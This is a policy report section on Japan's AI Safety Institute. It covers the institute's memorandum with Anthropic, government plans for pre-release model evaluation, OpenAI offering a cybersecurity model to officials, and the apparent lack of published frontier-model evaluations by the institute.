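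### Agreements with developers and the missing evaluations

The institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, before the new funding, and the relationship involved commercial interests from the start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi on the day of the signing. She thanked the company for working with the institute and for supporting start-ups and the government's use of AI, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan, for instance in a development centre.

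The Cabinet Office's April plan made the agreement more important, as the institute would evaluate new products from companies that had signed a memorandum, starting with language models and later moving to agents and physical AI. The institute may have to negotiate pre-release access separately or wait until a product is on sale. The LDP had called for agreements with the world's main developers, and the Cabinet Office planned to extend cooperation to other companies. The institute does not seem to have announced a second memorandum of this kind.

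In May 2026, OpenAI planned to give Japan's government a different kind of access, to an advanced cybersecurity model, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI proporcionará al Gobierno de Japón un modelo avanzado de IA* (2026). Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, said in Tokyo that officials had shown great interest. To prevent misuse, OpenAI would limit the number of users and monitor and audit their use. The model would help officials find weaknesses in government systems, but the article did not mention the institute or any independent evaluation of the model. Permission to use a model also may not include permission to attack its safeguards or publish the results.

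Under a draft of the July plan, the government would work more closely with developers and foreign government bodies to gain access to the latest models, and would use the evaluation results to press software companies to fix their products, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화* (2026). Working with the British or American institute could save Japan time, but Japan would still need the developer's consent and people who could contribute to the tests.

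A small staff does not rule out pre-release testing. According to the Cabinet Office, the American institute had about 30 people in 2024 and has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Japan's ¥8.8 billion is nearly six times the American institute's annual budget. However, the American institute benefits from having the leading developers in its own country, and it does not have to work through a dozen ministries. Japan may therefore gain more from a few good evaluators and a clear agreement on access than from reaching 60 people by a particular date.

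No evaluation of a frontier model by the institute's own staff seems to be public. The July overview lists guides, cooperation with companies and participation in the International Network, but no such evaluation. The institute may have done tests that it cannot disclose, especially if they concerned cyberattacks. But the government was still preparing the evaluation environment in July, so the institute had probably done little such testing by then. At an international meeting on AI security in November, Takaichi offered to use the institute's expertise in cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing.
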